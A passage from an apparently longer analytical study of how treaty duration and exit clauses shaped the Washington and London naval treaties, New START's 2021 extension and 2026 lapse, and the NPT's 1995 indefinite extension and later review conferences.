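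| Light cruisers | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 | 70% |
| Destroyers | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 | 70% |
| Submarines | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 | 100% |

Japan's overall tonnage came to 69.75 per cent of the American total, but its admirals cared most about heavy cruisers, so the negotiators delayed some of the American ones. The United States planned to have fifteen heavy cruisers by 1935 and agreed not to complete three more before 1936, 1937 and 1938 respectively. Japan would therefore have about 72 per cent of American heavy-cruiser tonnage in 1935, and its share would not fall to 60 per cent until 1938 at the earliest, when the London limits would already have expired.

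The London treaty also extended the pause in building capital ships to the end of 1936 and closed a gap in the Washington treaty, whose definition of an aircraft carrier left out ships of 10,000 tons or less. The eight-year review was supposed to consider technical changes like the new definition, but the powers made this one more than a year before the review was due.

Article 21 became known as the *escalator clause*. Any of the three powers could increase its tonnage if it believed that new warship construction by a country not bound by these limits materially affected its security. It had to tell the other two how much it was adding and why, but did not need their consent. They could then make a proportionate increase in the same categories.

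The escalator clause resembled the trade escape clauses that Rosendorff and Milner describe. A power that used it gave its partners the right to build more. The U.S. State Department's *Retention of naval tonnage* lists correspondence from 1936 about tonnage that all three powers retained under this clause and a rule on transfers between categories. But the clause did not help a power that objected to the ratio itself, because proportionate increases would leave it unchanged.

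Most of the London treaty of 1930, including the tonnage limits, expired at the end of 1936 without any party having to give notice. Its rules on submarine attacks against merchant ships had no time limit. The parties had to meet in 1935 to negotiate a replacement, and they agreed that nothing in the London treaty would prejudice their positions at that meeting.

### Japan's notice and the failed talks

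The London treaty caused a bitter struggle in Tokyo. Katō Kanji, the chief of the naval staff, insisted on 70 per cent in heavy cruisers, and Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi needed the emperor's help to overcome the opposition. Six weeks after Hamaguchi won approval for the treaty, an attacker shot him, and he later died. Katō Kanji's allies later drove supporters of the treaties from influential positions in the navy.

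At preliminary talks in London in 1934, Japan demanded a common upper limit for all three navies in place of the ratio. It also asked the other powers to join in ending the Washington treaty, but none agreed. *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State* explains that Japan therefore had to give notice alone under Article XXIII, and denies that it planned a naval build-up.

The United States received Japan's notice on 29 December 1934, two days before the cut-off. In *Statement of the Secretary of State, Mr. Cordell Hull*, Hull (1934) accepted that any nation had the right not to renew a treaty. He pointed out that the limits would bind Japan for two more years, which left time to negotiate. But he rejected equal fleets, arguing that countries with different defensive needs required equal security.

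The conference that Article XXIII required opened in London on 9 December 1935, according to the U.S. State Department's *London Naval Conference, 1935*. The United States and Britain still refused Japan parity, and the Japanese delegates walked out on 15 January 1936. In March, the United States, Britain and France signed a new treaty that limited battleships to 35,000 tons and 14-inch guns and was to run until the end of 1942.

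In March 1937 Japan declined to accept the 14-inch limit, as Anthony Eden, the British foreign secretary, told Parliament (Hansard, 1937). In 1938 the United States decided to invoke the new treaty's escalator clause, and the parties raised the limit for battleships to 45,000 tons.

All three major navies had begun to prepare for expansion before the Washington treaty ended. The encyclopedia entry *London Naval Treaties* dates Japan's planning for the *Yamato* class, the largest battleships in the world, to 1934. That year, President Franklin D. Roosevelt persuaded Congress to approve more than a hundred ships over eight years, which would bring the American fleet up to treaty strength. According to the naval-history site Navy General Board, Britain approved a schedule in January 1936 to start ten new battleships by 1940–41.

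### Why Japan left

Japan left the treaty even though it had not clearly damaged Japanese security. Costlow reports that most historians think Japan gained more than any other country, militarily and politically, from the Washington conference. Katō Tomosaburō saw an advantage in holding the United States and Britain, which had far greater resources, to a ratio of 10:10:6. But he died in 1923, and Katō Kanji became the leading figure among officers who considered the ratio humiliating.

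Historians largely explain Japan's exit by this conflict inside the navy. Asada (1993), in *The Revolt against the Washington Treaty*, uses Japanese naval records to trace how officers, especially on the Naval General Staff, turned against the Navy Ministry's policy. The conflict does not explain why the civilian government failed to stop them. Fatton (2017), in *Institutional Dynamics, Civil-Military Relations and Japan's 1936 Withdrawal from the Washington System*, asks why ministers adopted the navy's demands despite the risk, and calls the rejection of arms control a decisive step towards the Pacific War. Dingman argues that nobody in Tokyo dared to oppose the admirals after a narrowly averted coup. The American ambassador, Joseph Grew, had reported rumours of assassination plots among young officers two days before Japan gave notice.

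Dingman also partly blames Britain and the United States, because their leaders did not put their prestige behind the last conference as their predecessors had in 1930. He thinks the treaty collapsed mainly because the conditions that had made it possible had changed. In 1921, the war had left people doubting the value of battleships, and governments wanted to cut spending. By 1936, fleets had become measures of national status, and government spending, even on warships, seemed to revive economies.

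### The scheduled way out

Article XXIII made Japan's exit easier to defend. Davis, in *The Chairman of the American Delegation (Davis) to the Secretary of State*, advised against condemning Japan for "doing something she has a legal right to do". *The Times* of London, quoted in Papers Past's *Naval Treaty*, considered the exit grave but "universally foreseen", and complained that Japanese diplomacy had made it look like a mere formality.

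It is harder to show that the clause caused the exit. Japan had to give notice to end the treaty, and it could have done so in any later year on the same terms. The lack of a lawful exit had not stopped Japan from violating the Nine-Power Treaty on China, which it had signed on the same day as the naval treaty. Davis contrasted that illegal violation with the notice. A government prepared to break the Nine-Power Treaty might have broken a permanent naval treaty too. The 1935 conference date probably mattered more to Japanese politics than the end date in Article XXIII, because it let opponents of the ratio know when the next negotiation would come.

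The clause also protected the other powers by giving them two years' public warning, during which the ban on new capital ships still applied. The treaty's replacement rules allowed three years between starting a ship and retiring the one it replaced. If three years was a realistic building time, about five years would pass between Japan's notice and its first new battleship. A state that obeyed the treaty until it ended would therefore have had difficulty exceeding the limits soon after giving notice.

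The historian John Maurer, whom Costlow quotes, thinks Britain and the United States should have treated the treaty's end as a warning and used that time to rearm faster. He argues that their delay gave Japan a reason to strike in 1941, before they caught up. A Japanese government paper from September 1941 supports his argument, because in it the government warned that American naval power would surpass Japan's after the following autumn. Grew (1934), in *The Ambassador in Japan (Grew) to the Secretary of State*, had argued that Japanese policy assumed the United States would never build up to its treaty limits, and that Japan would seek a compromise once the United States did. He also predicted, wrongly, that Japan would under no circumstances start a naval race.

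### What the term bought

The treaty lasted thirteen years and four months from its entry into force. The powers scrapped ships as it required. According to Dingman, historians now generally agree that the naval treaties reduced defence spending and promoted international harmony. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) looks to the Washington treaty as a precedent for AI and also considers it a relative success.

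Some of this restraint might have happened anyway. Costlow argues that arms control mostly confirms decisions governments have already made. In 1919 Britain had told its armed forces to plan on the assumption of no great war for ten years, and Congress was trying to balance the budget. Katō Tomosaburō had privately concluded that Japan could not afford its planned fleet and wanted an excuse to scrap it. These pressures explain why the powers were willing to stop building in 1922, but a treaty still helped because each could cut its fleet knowing the others had promised to do the same.

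The claim that a permanent treaty would not have secured this restraint is plausible for 1922, but the evidence for it is indirect. Japan accepted 60 per cent of the American and British capital-ship tonnage in return for a freeze on Pacific bases and permission to keep the battleship *Mutsu*, and its leaders also feared American shipbuilding. If Katō Tomosaburō was right that the ratio favoured Japan, he had reason to want it to last.

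The case is stronger for 1930. The heavy-cruiser compromise depended on the London treaty's short duration, because Japan could accept a nominal 60 per cent knowing that its actual share would stay higher until the limits expired. Even so, Hamaguchi barely got the treaty approved. A treaty with a permanent limit of 60 per cent would probably have failed.

### Whether another clause would have saved it

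A clause that let Japan leave without ending the treaty for everyone would have changed little. The United States and Britain had accepted limits largely because Japan did, and the powers that still wanted limits signed a new treaty only ten weeks after the walkout. A longer minimum term would have made Japan's departure in 1936 unlawful, but the admirals who wanted parity would have had just as much influence over the government.

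More frequent reviews would have met the same obstacle as the conference of 1935–36. Koremenos's case for renegotiation depends on the parties finding a new bargain, but Japan wanted parity, and the United States and Britain preferred an arms race they expected to win. Japanese historians writing after the war argued that the chance was missed in Tokyo, where stronger political leaders might have restrained the admirals and perhaps avoided the war.

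## New START, 2010–2026

New START was the last treaty to limit the American and Russian nuclear arsenals. The two countries signed it on 8 April 2010, and it entered into force on 5 February 2011, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2017). Like the London naval treaty of 1930, it ended on a date fixed in advance, 5 February 2026, without notice from either side. Russia had suspended its participation three years earlier, during the war in Ukraine, which makes it harder to judge how much damage the end date did.

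### Limits and inspections

The treaty covered strategic arms, the long-range weapons with which each country could strike the other: intercontinental missiles based on land, missiles launched from submarines, and heavy bombers. Article II, in NTI's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*, set three ceilings for each side:

- 1,550 warheads on deployed missiles and bombers
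- 700 deployed missiles and bombers
- 800 missile launchers and bombers, whether deployed or not

The last of these was a safeguard against breakout. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains that it stopped either side from keeping a large stock of spare launchers and bombers. The counting rules were looser for bombers, each of which counted as one warhead although it could carry 16 to 20. A fleet of 60 therefore used up 60 of the 1,550 warheads allowed but could carry at least 960. Warheads in storage did not count, so either country could enlarge its deployed force fairly quickly after the treaty ended by putting them back on missiles.

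To check the numbers, the two sides kept a shared database, gave every missile a unique identifier and notified each other of changes. Russia, for example, gave 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuelled missile left its factory at Votkinsk. Each side could make 18 short-notice inspections a year. On ten of them, inspectors at an operational base could choose a missile and count its warheads, which the hosts were allowed to cover. Satellites can count silos and submarines, but they cannot show how many warheads a missile carries. The other eight inspections were for sites that held only non-deployed weapons.

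The parties had seven years to meet the limits, and both announced in February 2018 that they had done so. The full limits therefore applied for only three years of the original ten-year term.

### Article XIV and the term of START I

Article XIV kept the treaty in force for ten years unless a new agreement on strategic arms replaced it sooner. If either party raised the question of an extension, both had to consider it, and they could extend the treaty for "no more than five years". Either party could also withdraw under a supreme-interests clause, which required a statement of reasons and three months' notice.

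START I, signed in 1991, was the model for New START. It had a 15-year term and allowed successive five-year extensions. The US State Department's *START Treaty* lists much higher limits than New START's, but START I counted warheads differently, attributing a set number to each type of missile.

| | START I | New START |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1994 | 2011 |
| Initial term | 15 years | 10 years |
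| Extension by agreement | Five years at a time, repeatable | No more than five years |
| Warheads | 6,000 | 1,550 |
| Deployed missiles and bombers | 1,600 | 700 |
| Lapsed | December 2009 | February 2026 |

New START was usually read as allowing only one extension, and the Russian state news agency TASS describes the option that way, although the treaty does not explicitly set that limit. The parties could still have prolonged the treaty beyond 2026 by amending it, but an amendment required the same procedure as the original treaty, which in the United States meant a two-thirds vote in the Senate. An extension under Article XIV did not require a new Senate vote. The Senate had approved New START by 71 votes to 26, six more than it needed.

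### The extension of February 2021

On 3 February 2021, the parties agreed to extend the treaty for the full five years allowed, two days before it would have lapsed and two weeks after President Biden took office.

The end date forced a decision, but the two governments chose to keep the old terms. The timing also mattered, because the deadline fell sixteen days after a change of US president, which the negotiators of 2010 could not have foreseen. President Trump's first government had not extended the treaty, and if the ten years had run out a month earlier, on 5 January, New START might well have ended.

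### A suspension the treaty did not provide for

Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. TASS begins its account of the treaty's crisis in August 2022, when Russia notified the United States that it was temporarily closing its sites to inspectors, six months after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. On 21 February 2023 Russia announced it was suspending the treaty. President Putin argued that the two countries had concluded their arms treaties in a climate of trust that no longer existed (RTVE, *Rusia abre la puerta a un diálogo sobre "los riesgos nucleares"*, 2026). The Biden administration called the suspension irresponsible.

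New START had no clause on suspension. General treaty law allows suspension on some grounds, such as a material breach by the other side, but Article XIV offered a single party only withdrawal, which would have freed the United States from the limits as well. Suspension suited Russia better because it kept American inspectors away from Russian bases while the ceilings on American forces stayed in place. The United States responded by withholding its own data but did not withdraw either.

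New START's limits stayed in place after inspections stopped. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New START Fact Sheet*, as edited in February 2024, still described both sides as at or below those limits, though both governments and outsiders had less and less basis for saying so. The full limits and the inspections had operated together for only about 25 months of the treaty's 15 years, from February 2018 to March 2020.

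### The offer of September 2025

On 22 September 2025, Russia proposed that it and the United States keep observing the treaty's central limits for a year after it expired. This political commitment would not have required ratification. According to the Arms Control Association, the United States did not respond to the proposal.

RTVE reports that the second Trump government considered the treaty obsolete because it left out China. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimates that China had between 100 and 200 warheads in 2006 and more than 600 in 2026.

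New START lapsed on 5 February 2026. Two days later, in the podcast *(Just Like) New START is Over*, arms control specialists Lewis and Stein (2026) mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the governments discussed what might come next. They did not present the deal as confirmed. If it existed, it ran out in August.

### Since the lapse

Neither the Arms Control Association's summary, last reviewed in April 2026, nor *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* (Kimball, June 2026) reports that Russia or the United States has exceeded the old ceilings. The lack of such reports is weak evidence of restraint, because a country could add stored warheads to its missiles without building anything that a satellite would see, and nobody now has a right to inspect. Kimball treats a nuclear build-up as a serious risk for the years ahead.

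The lapse ended the legal duty to exchange data, which neither side was fully performing by then. It also ended the ban on hiding weapons from the other side's satellites. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* notes that both countries still carry out Cold War risk-reduction measures and still have an agreement to notify each other before certain missile launches.

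Talks on a successor had not begun by late November 2026. Kimball wrote in June that no nuclear-armed states were negotiating limits, and that the two largest arsenals had no agreed limits for the first time since 1972. At that spring's review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the United States proposed multilateral talks on transparency, risk reduction and nuclear testing. China and Russia urged the United States to accept the one-year offer instead. Sergei Ryabkov, Russia's deputy foreign minister, said in June that he saw American signals about discussing strategic stability but that there was no dialogue (Rossiyskaya Gazeta, *Рябков*, 2026). He added that American policy towards Russia would have to change first.

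In July Gennady Gatilov, Russia's envoy to the UN in Geneva, blamed the treaty's end on an American wish to use its "breakaway nuclear capability", according to the state outlet Sputnik's *New START Treaty Not Extended Due to US Desire to Maintain Nuclear* (2026). His accusation comes from an interested party and omits that the parties had already used the treaty's extension. By October the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, wanted talks urgently. He claims in 24 Chasa's *Кремъл настоява за спешно подновяване на ядрения диалог със САЩ* that the world has no legal framework for strategic stability for the first time in history, though it had no such limits before 1972 either. Kommersant's *Рубио* (2026) reports that Marco Rubio, the American secretary of state, welcomed the idea of a meeting of the three leaders on arms control but did not know whether Beijing was ready for it.

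The three leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The nuclear paragraph of their statement, in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), repeats that a nuclear war cannot be won and promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation, but contains no ceilings, dates or inspections. Portal Obronny's *Kontrola zbrojeń po New START*, a Polish analysis, says that Putin again offered to respect the central limits while negotiators worked on a new framework, and that Trump refused. Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit With Nuclear Arms Control* mentions no such exchange. On 20 November, Ryabkov said there were no grounds to expect formal talks soon, either with the United States alone or with China as well, according to Interfax's *Рябков не видит оснований для скорого возобновления диалога о ядерных вооружениях*.

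China is the main obstacle to a three-way treaty. Kang explains that it insists on large cuts by the United States and Russia before it accepts any limit. Portal Obronny argues that China's reluctance is more than a bargaining position. A country that promises never to use nuclear weapons first needs its forces to survive an attack, and a small force survives partly because the enemy does not know where it is, which inspections would reveal. The European Council on Foreign Relations suggests a more modest step, in which all three countries voluntarily keep to 700 deployed missiles and bombers. China could probably accept that number because it would be unlikely to reach it even with a missile in every launcher. But without inspections, the United States and Russia would have to trust that China was keeping to the limit.

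### Did the end date force a renegotiation?

A limit on extensions is supposed to stop states from keeping an outdated treaty indefinitely. New START did not cover China or stored warheads, and by 2026 its terms were almost sixteen years old. If the parties could renew it without limit, they might never replace it, which is harder.

The end of START I offers some support for this argument. As it neared expiry, the parties negotiated a replacement with lower limits and a direct count of warheads. They signed it four months late, and it entered into force 14 months after START I expired. In the interim, a 2002 treaty still limited warhead numbers but provided for no inspections. However, START I had no cap on the number of extensions, and the parties replaced it when they could have renewed it. The example therefore shows that a deadline can help governments that already want a new treaty,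 but not that they need a cap on extensions.

The parties extended New START in 2021, and it expired in 2026 without a successor. The limit on its duration did not produce the renegotiation on which Koremenos's case for a limited term rests.

Critics of a fixed term point out that it can remove limits when relations are at their worst and the limits are most useful. The negotiators agreed in 2010 that the treaty would end by February 2026 at the latest, and that date fell in the fourth year of a war in which the United States had armed Russia's opponent. Finke, writing about possible AI agreements, adds that parties who expect no renewal can use the last years of a term to prepare for its end. New START allowed both countries to modernise their weapons within its ceilings, so they could have prepared lawfully.

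The parties' conduct lends some support to this criticism. For almost three years after the suspension, either party could have ended the limits by giving three months' notice, but neither did. Russia likewise stayed in START I when the United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty in 2002, although the Soviet Union had declared that such a withdrawal would justify leaving. Because New START had an end date, the American government could let the limits lapse by leaving a letter unanswered, whereas without one it would have had to give notice itself.

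The United States might have given notice of withdrawal even if the treaty had been permanent. Either China's build-up or Russia's suspension would have served as an extraordinary event. A government that would not make a one-year promise requiring neither inspections nor ratification was probably not eager to stay in a permanent treaty. This suggests that the cap on extensions did less harm than the fixed term, because even if New START had allowed repeated extensions, as START I did, the United States would still have had to agree to one.

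### The term and the war

The treaty lost most of its verification because of the war in Ukraine. The pandemic had already stopped inspections, but Russia refused to resume them after the invasion and then suspended the data exchange. The treaty's end date did not cause this, and a permanent treaty without a suspension clause would have been just as vulnerable.

The treaty's legal limits ended because its term ran out. Without an end date, the treaty would most likely still have been suspended in February 2026, with limits that both countries claimed to respect and neither could properly verify. It would have been worth less than the treaty as it operated in 2018, but a later government could have revived it without a new vote in the Senate.

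New START has no successor for more than one reason. The war in Ukraine has made talks between Russia and the United States much harder, and Ryabkov's demand for a change in American policy shows that this is still true. The dispute over China is separate, because a ceasefire in Ukraine would not make China accept inspections, and it would not by itself persuade the United States to sign another treaty without China.

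## The Non-Proliferation Treaty: from a 25-year term to permanence

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) entered into force on 5 March 1970 with an initial term of 25 years. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia (originally the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China. The other parties promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections, known as safeguards, by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return, they may use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes, and Article VI commits all parties to negotiate in good faith on disarmament.

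In 1995 the parties made the treaty permanent, so it did not expire as New START did. Critics argue that this decision deprived the states without nuclear weapons of their best means of pressing the five parties that have them to disarm. Defenders reply that the treaty has kept almost all its members. North Korea has left, and some Iranian politicians want their country to do the same.

### How the treaty got a 25-year term

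The American draft of 1965 and the Soviet draft of 1967 both proposed a treaty with no end date. Onderco's *Networked Nonproliferation* traces the 25-year term to the United States' European allies, who felt that the treaty was aimed at them.

American officials had expected objections, because under the treaty non-nuclear states would give up nuclear weapons permanently while the nuclear powers had no deadline for ending the arms race. They hoped that a review clause would satisfy the critics. According to an American background paper of February 1967, the parties would meet after five years, and the non-nuclear states could then ask the nuclear powers to show that the treaty was leading towards disarmament and not simply preserving their monopoly.

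The Europeans worried about technology as well as disarmament. In January 1967 Gunther Diehl, director of planning at the West German foreign ministry, told an American official that the treaty could make it harder for German industry to keep up with modern technology. Switzerland found a permanent commitment hard to imagine in a field as unpredictable as nuclear science. Late in 1967 it added that states without nuclear weapons could not bind themselves indefinitely if the nuclear powers made no progress in limiting their own weapons.

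Roberto Caracciolo, Italy's representative at the Geneva disarmament talks, made the best-known objection. He said that an "iron corset" imprisoning future generations would be in danger of bursting because it could not adjust to changing conditions. Italy also worried about the regional balance of power and the treaty's effect on European political cooperation.

Italy proposed that the treaty last X years and renew automatically for the same period, and that states could withdraw on six months' notice. If X had been 25, a state could have left in 1995 while the treaty continued for everyone else. The Soviet Union refused to let parties leave so easily after the first term, so the joint American–Soviet draft dropped that right to withdraw and replaced X with 25. Mohamed Shaker, whose history of the negotiations Onderco cites, thinks the negotiators chose 25 because the nuclear era was barely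 25 years old.

Few governments welcomed the compromise. West Germany wanted a term of five to ten years, and Tanzania complained that developing countries would stay technologically backward for 25 years. When Italy tried to revive its proposal for an easy exit, Dean Rusk, the American secretary of state, wrote an agitated note to his Italian counterpart, Amintore Fanfani, arguing that the United States had already met all of Italy's demands. Italy gave way and voted for the draft.

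The Italian proposal would have let each government decide whether to stay after the first term, whereas under the compromise the parties would decide together. A state that disagreed with the result could leave only under the treaty's supreme-interests clause, Article X.1, by giving three months' notice, with reasons, to the other parties and the UN Security Council.

The Europeans' doubts about technology and security fit Koremenos's learning model. By 1995 the same governments supported a permanent treaty, as the model would predict if they had learned that the treaty suited them. Onderco writes that they also supported it because the United States had compensated its allies with conventional military aid, guarantees of protection and arrangements for sharing nuclear weapons, and because several European countries had come to see nuclear weapons as undesirable. The treaty thus became more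 attractive partly because of benefits the United States could provide without renegotiating the text.

### What the parties could decide in 1995

Article X.2 required a conference 25 years after the treaty entered into force. The conference had to decide whether the treaty would continue indefinitely or for "an additional fixed period or periods". The decision needed a majority of all the parties, not just of those present, so abstaining or not attending had the same effect as voting no. In 1995, 175 of the 178 parties attended, and 90 votes were necessary.

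A majority of the parties could extend the treaty for all of them, including those that voted against extension. No parliament had to ratify the decision, because each party had accepted the procedure when it joined. Amending the NPT is much harder. An amendment needs the approval of a majority that includes all five nuclear-weapon states and every party on the IAEA's board, and it then binds only the states that ratify it.

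The article did not allow the conference to end the treaty immediately, because even the shortest extension would have kept it in force for a further period. The drafters also did not specify what would happen if no option won a majority, and lawyers disagreed about whether the treaty would then lapse.

Besides permanence, governments and scholars discussed these alternatives:

| Option | What would happen when a period ended |
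|---|---|
| One further fixed period | The treaty would end unless the parties amended it |
| Rolling periods, "green light" | The treaty would end unless a majority voted to continue |
| Rolling periods, "red light" | The treaty would continue unless a majority voted to stop |
| Conditional extension | The treaty would continue only if the nuclear powers had met agreed disarmament targets |

The choice between the two kinds of rolling period could have determined whether the treaty survived. Suppose that at the end of a period 80 of the 178 parties want to continue, 40 want to stop and 58 abstain. The treaty would end under the green-light rule, because its supporters are ten votes short of the 90 needed to continue it, but would survive under the red-light rule, because its opponents are 50 votes short of the 90 needed to end it. The green-light rule would therefore have given undecided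 governments far more bargaining power.

Extending the treaty for a single further period was risky because Article X.2 provided for only one extension conference. When that period ended, the parties would have had to amend the treaty to keep it in force. Conditional extension would have put the most direct pressure on the nuclear powers, but Article X.2 mentioned only periods of time, so it was doubtful that the parties could add conditions. They would also have had to agree later on whether the nuclear powers had met those conditions.

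### The American campaign

The United States became the leading advocate of permanence, which it had wanted since its first draft of the treaty. By then the main opposition came from the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of more than a hundred mostly developing countries. Onderco writes that its members largely act as a bloc, and that supporters of indefinite extension had good reason to fear the movement would block the decision. Its members cared less about nuclear technology than the Europeans had in 1968, but complained that the treaty had done too little to bring about disarmament.

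President Clinton's government put Ambassador Thomas Graham in charge of the campaign, and he visited dozens of capitals to ask for support. In January 1995, the United States also dropped its demand for a special right to withdraw from the planned nuclear test ban treaty after ten years. That demand was obviously inconsistent with asking other governments to commit themselves permanently to the NPT, which the United States would do three months later.

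The nuclear powers also offered assurances about not using nuclear weapons against treaty members that had none. The Security Council took note of these statements in Resolution 984, adopted six days before the conference opened.

A narrow majority would have satisfied Article X.2, but it would have left dozens of states in a permanent treaty they had voted against. The United States and its partners therefore wanted as much support as possible. Western governments wanted an open vote, but some non-aligned governments asked for a secret ballot, which would have let a state break a promise to Washington without anyone knowing.

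Ministers from the non-aligned countries met in Bandung, Indonesia, during the conference but could not agree on an alternative to permanence. South Africa, which had dismantled its nuclear weapons before joining the treaty in 1991, supported permanence and proposed combining it with disarmament principles and a stronger review process. Indonesia and ten other states proposed rolling periods of 25 years. Canada gathered more than a hundred sponsors for a resolution in favour of permanence, so by early May it was clear that the United States had the votes.

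### The package of 11 May 1995

The conference's president, Jayantha Dhanapala of Sri Lanka, wanted to avoid a vote that would divide the parties. In talks with a smaller group of delegations, he turned the South African ideas into a package of three decisions:

- The first strengthened the review process. The parties would hold a review conference every five years and preparatory meetings in each of the three years before it. The treaty itself guaranteed only the first review, in 1975, and left later ones to a request from a majority of the parties.
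- The second set out principles and objectives. It called for a treaty banning nuclear tests no later than 1996, early talks on ending the production of material for nuclear weapons, and systematic efforts to reduce the number of weapons.
- The third recorded that a majority of the parties favoured indefinite extension, and that the treaty would therefore continue in force indefinitely.

The package also needed the support of Arab governments, which objected to making the treaty permanent while Israel, widely believed to have nuclear weapons, remained outside it. They wanted a resolution that named Israel. Russia, Britain and the United States sponsored a compromise that did not. It called for a Middle East free of nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction, and urged all states in the region outside the NPT to join.

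The conference adopted the decisions and the resolution on 11 May 1995 without a vote. The wording of the third decision made this possible, because opponents could accept that a majority existed without saying they belonged to it. Several governments, including those of Egypt, Syria and Malaysia, explained their objections afterwards.

The two sides got different kinds of promises. Indefinite extension took legal effect at once because Article X.2 authorised it. The disarmament objectives and the Middle East resolution did not change the treaty's text, and governments still disagree about how binding they are.

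### The review record

At each review conference, the parties try to agree on a final document by consensus, so any party can block it. The results since 1975 have been mixed.

| Conference | Consensus review document | Main result or dispute |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | Yes | Final declaration |
| 1980 | No | Disarmament and a test ban |
| 1985 | Yes | Final declaration that recorded disagreement on a test ban |
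| 1990 | No | A test ban |
| 1995 | No | Extension package adopted, but no agreed review |
| 2000 | Yes | Thirteen steps towards disarmament |
| 2005 | No | Earlier disarmament promises, Iran and the Middle East |
| 2010 | Yes | Action plan with 64 points |
| 2015 | No | A conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction |
| 2022 | No | The Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in Ukraine |
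| 2026 | No | Iran |

In 2015 the United States blocked the final document over the proposed Middle East conference (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026, *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*). The 1995 Middle East resolution, which had helped make the treaty permanent, thus contributed to the failure of the 2015 review. In 2022 Russia objected to references to its occupation of the Zaporizhzhia plant.

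### What blocked the 2026 conference

The conference that ended on 22 May 2026 was the third in a row without a consensus document. The most direct cause was a dispute between the United States and Iran. Israel and the United States had attacked Iranian nuclear facilities in June 2025, and a second war had begun in February 2026. The American delegation insisted on a sentence saying Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its facilities, which had been under IAEA safeguards.

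The conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, decided not to put the draft to the meeting. Elbahtimy (2026) explains in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* that doing so can force the remaining objectors to block a text in public and bear the blame for failure. No country formally vetoed the draft, so each side could blame the other.

Viet had already cut the draft from thirteen pages to eight to try to reach agreement. He dropped a paragraph on North Korea's nuclear weapons and another on the safety of the Zaporizhzhia plant, apparently because Russia objected. South Korea, Japan and several European states were unhappy with the result. The draft also no longer mentioned nuclear sharing, under which the United States keeps nuclear weapons in some allied countries.

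The five nuclear powers quarrelled about one another's arsenals but worked together to weaken the section on disarmament. According to Kimball, they removed every passage that would have committed them to begin disarmament negotiations, or even to pursue discussions urgently. The remaining draft called for "constructive dialogue", which might help bring about arms control talks later. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists other losses, including a call for a successor to New START and the principle that the treaty's indefinite extension does not entitle the nuclear powers to keep their weapons indefinitely.

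An attempt to improve the review process also failed. Earlier drafts would have required the nuclear powers to report on their arsenals and policies in every review cycle and discuss the reports with the other parties. The last draft limited this to the next cycle and moved it into a "private plenary", a term that nobody had clearly defined. After the talks failed, the United States proposed adopting the section on reviews separately. Japan supported this, but Russia and China objected, and the conference did not adopt it. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also lists Iran as an objector.

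Observers disagree about how much these failures matter. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the legal obligations remain in force whatever happens at a review. Before the conference, some specialists had argued that the treaty could work from day to day without a final document. Elbahtimy calls this a "self-soothing" argument, because a treaty also depends on its members' willingness to invest in it. The American delegate wondered whether the conference had made the review process irrelevant.

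The next review will take place in 2031, after the parties failed to agree on a Dutch-backed proposal to hold it a year earlier. By then, 21 years will have passed since the last review that ended in consensus. Chatham House recommends that governments stop using these meetings to judge ongoing wars. It points to 1985, when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a final document even though their arsenals were close to their Cold War peak and Israel had bombed a safeguarded reactor in Iraq four years before.

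### Did permanence cost the non-nuclear states their leverage?

Critics of permanence point to the bargain of 1995, when the treaty's future was uncertain and the nuclear powers made promises to secure it. Those powers no longer have to win a vote to keep the treaty in force, and their conduct in 2026 suggests that they feel less pressure to compromise. The critics would have preferred another fixed term, so that the non-nuclear states could ask for evidence of disarmament before renewing their own commitment.

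The fate of the package supports part of this argument. Governments finished negotiating the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, as they had promised, but it still lacks nine of the ratifications it needs to enter into force, including those of the United States, Russia and China. Negotiations to ban the production of fissile material for weapons have never properly started. Only the test-ban talks had a deadline, so the non-nuclear states might have got more from the package if they had asked for more deadlines.

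But the same record shows that the 25-year term achieved little before 1995. The superpowers' arsenals grew for much of that time, even though the parties knew that a vote on extension was coming. Two of the four reviews before 1995 failed, including the 1990 conference, the last before the vote. Four of the six reviews since 1995 have failed. That is somewhat worse, but there are too few conferences to blame permanence for the difference, especially since wars in Ukraine and Iran explain much of what went wrong at the last two. The documents of 2000 and 2010 also contained more detailed disarmament promises than any the parties had agreed while the treaty had an end date.

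Countries without nuclear weapons would have found it hard to carry out the threat to let the treaty end, because its main benefit to them is that their neighbours do not acquire nuclear weapons either. Egypt, for example, might have voted against renewal to protest at Israel's arsenal, but ending the treaty would also have freed Iran, Iraq and others to build nuclear weapons. The nuclear powers could see that most non-nuclear states needed the treaty, which weakened any threat to vote against it.

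Defenders of permanence also point to the treaty's membership, which has risen from 178 parties in 1995 to 191, by the United Nations' count. Continued membership is only moderate evidence of satisfaction, since leaving would arouse suspicion and could bring sanctions or an attack. Decisions to join are more informative, because Brazil joined in 1998 and Cuba in 2002 knowing that the treaty was permanent and that the nuclear powers had not disarmed. Chatham House adds that far fewer countries have nuclear weapons than analysts feared in the 1960s, though alliances and American pressure are part of the reason.

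A renewable term would also have been risky. If the parties had chosen 25-year periods that needed a vote to continue, the first would have ended in 2020. The pandemic forced them to postpone that year's review until August 2022, six months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. They would have needed a majority of all members to renew the treaty, voting either remotely during the pandemic or during a dispute over the war. Most governments would probably still have voted to keep the treaty, but a state that wanted something in return could have withheld its support.

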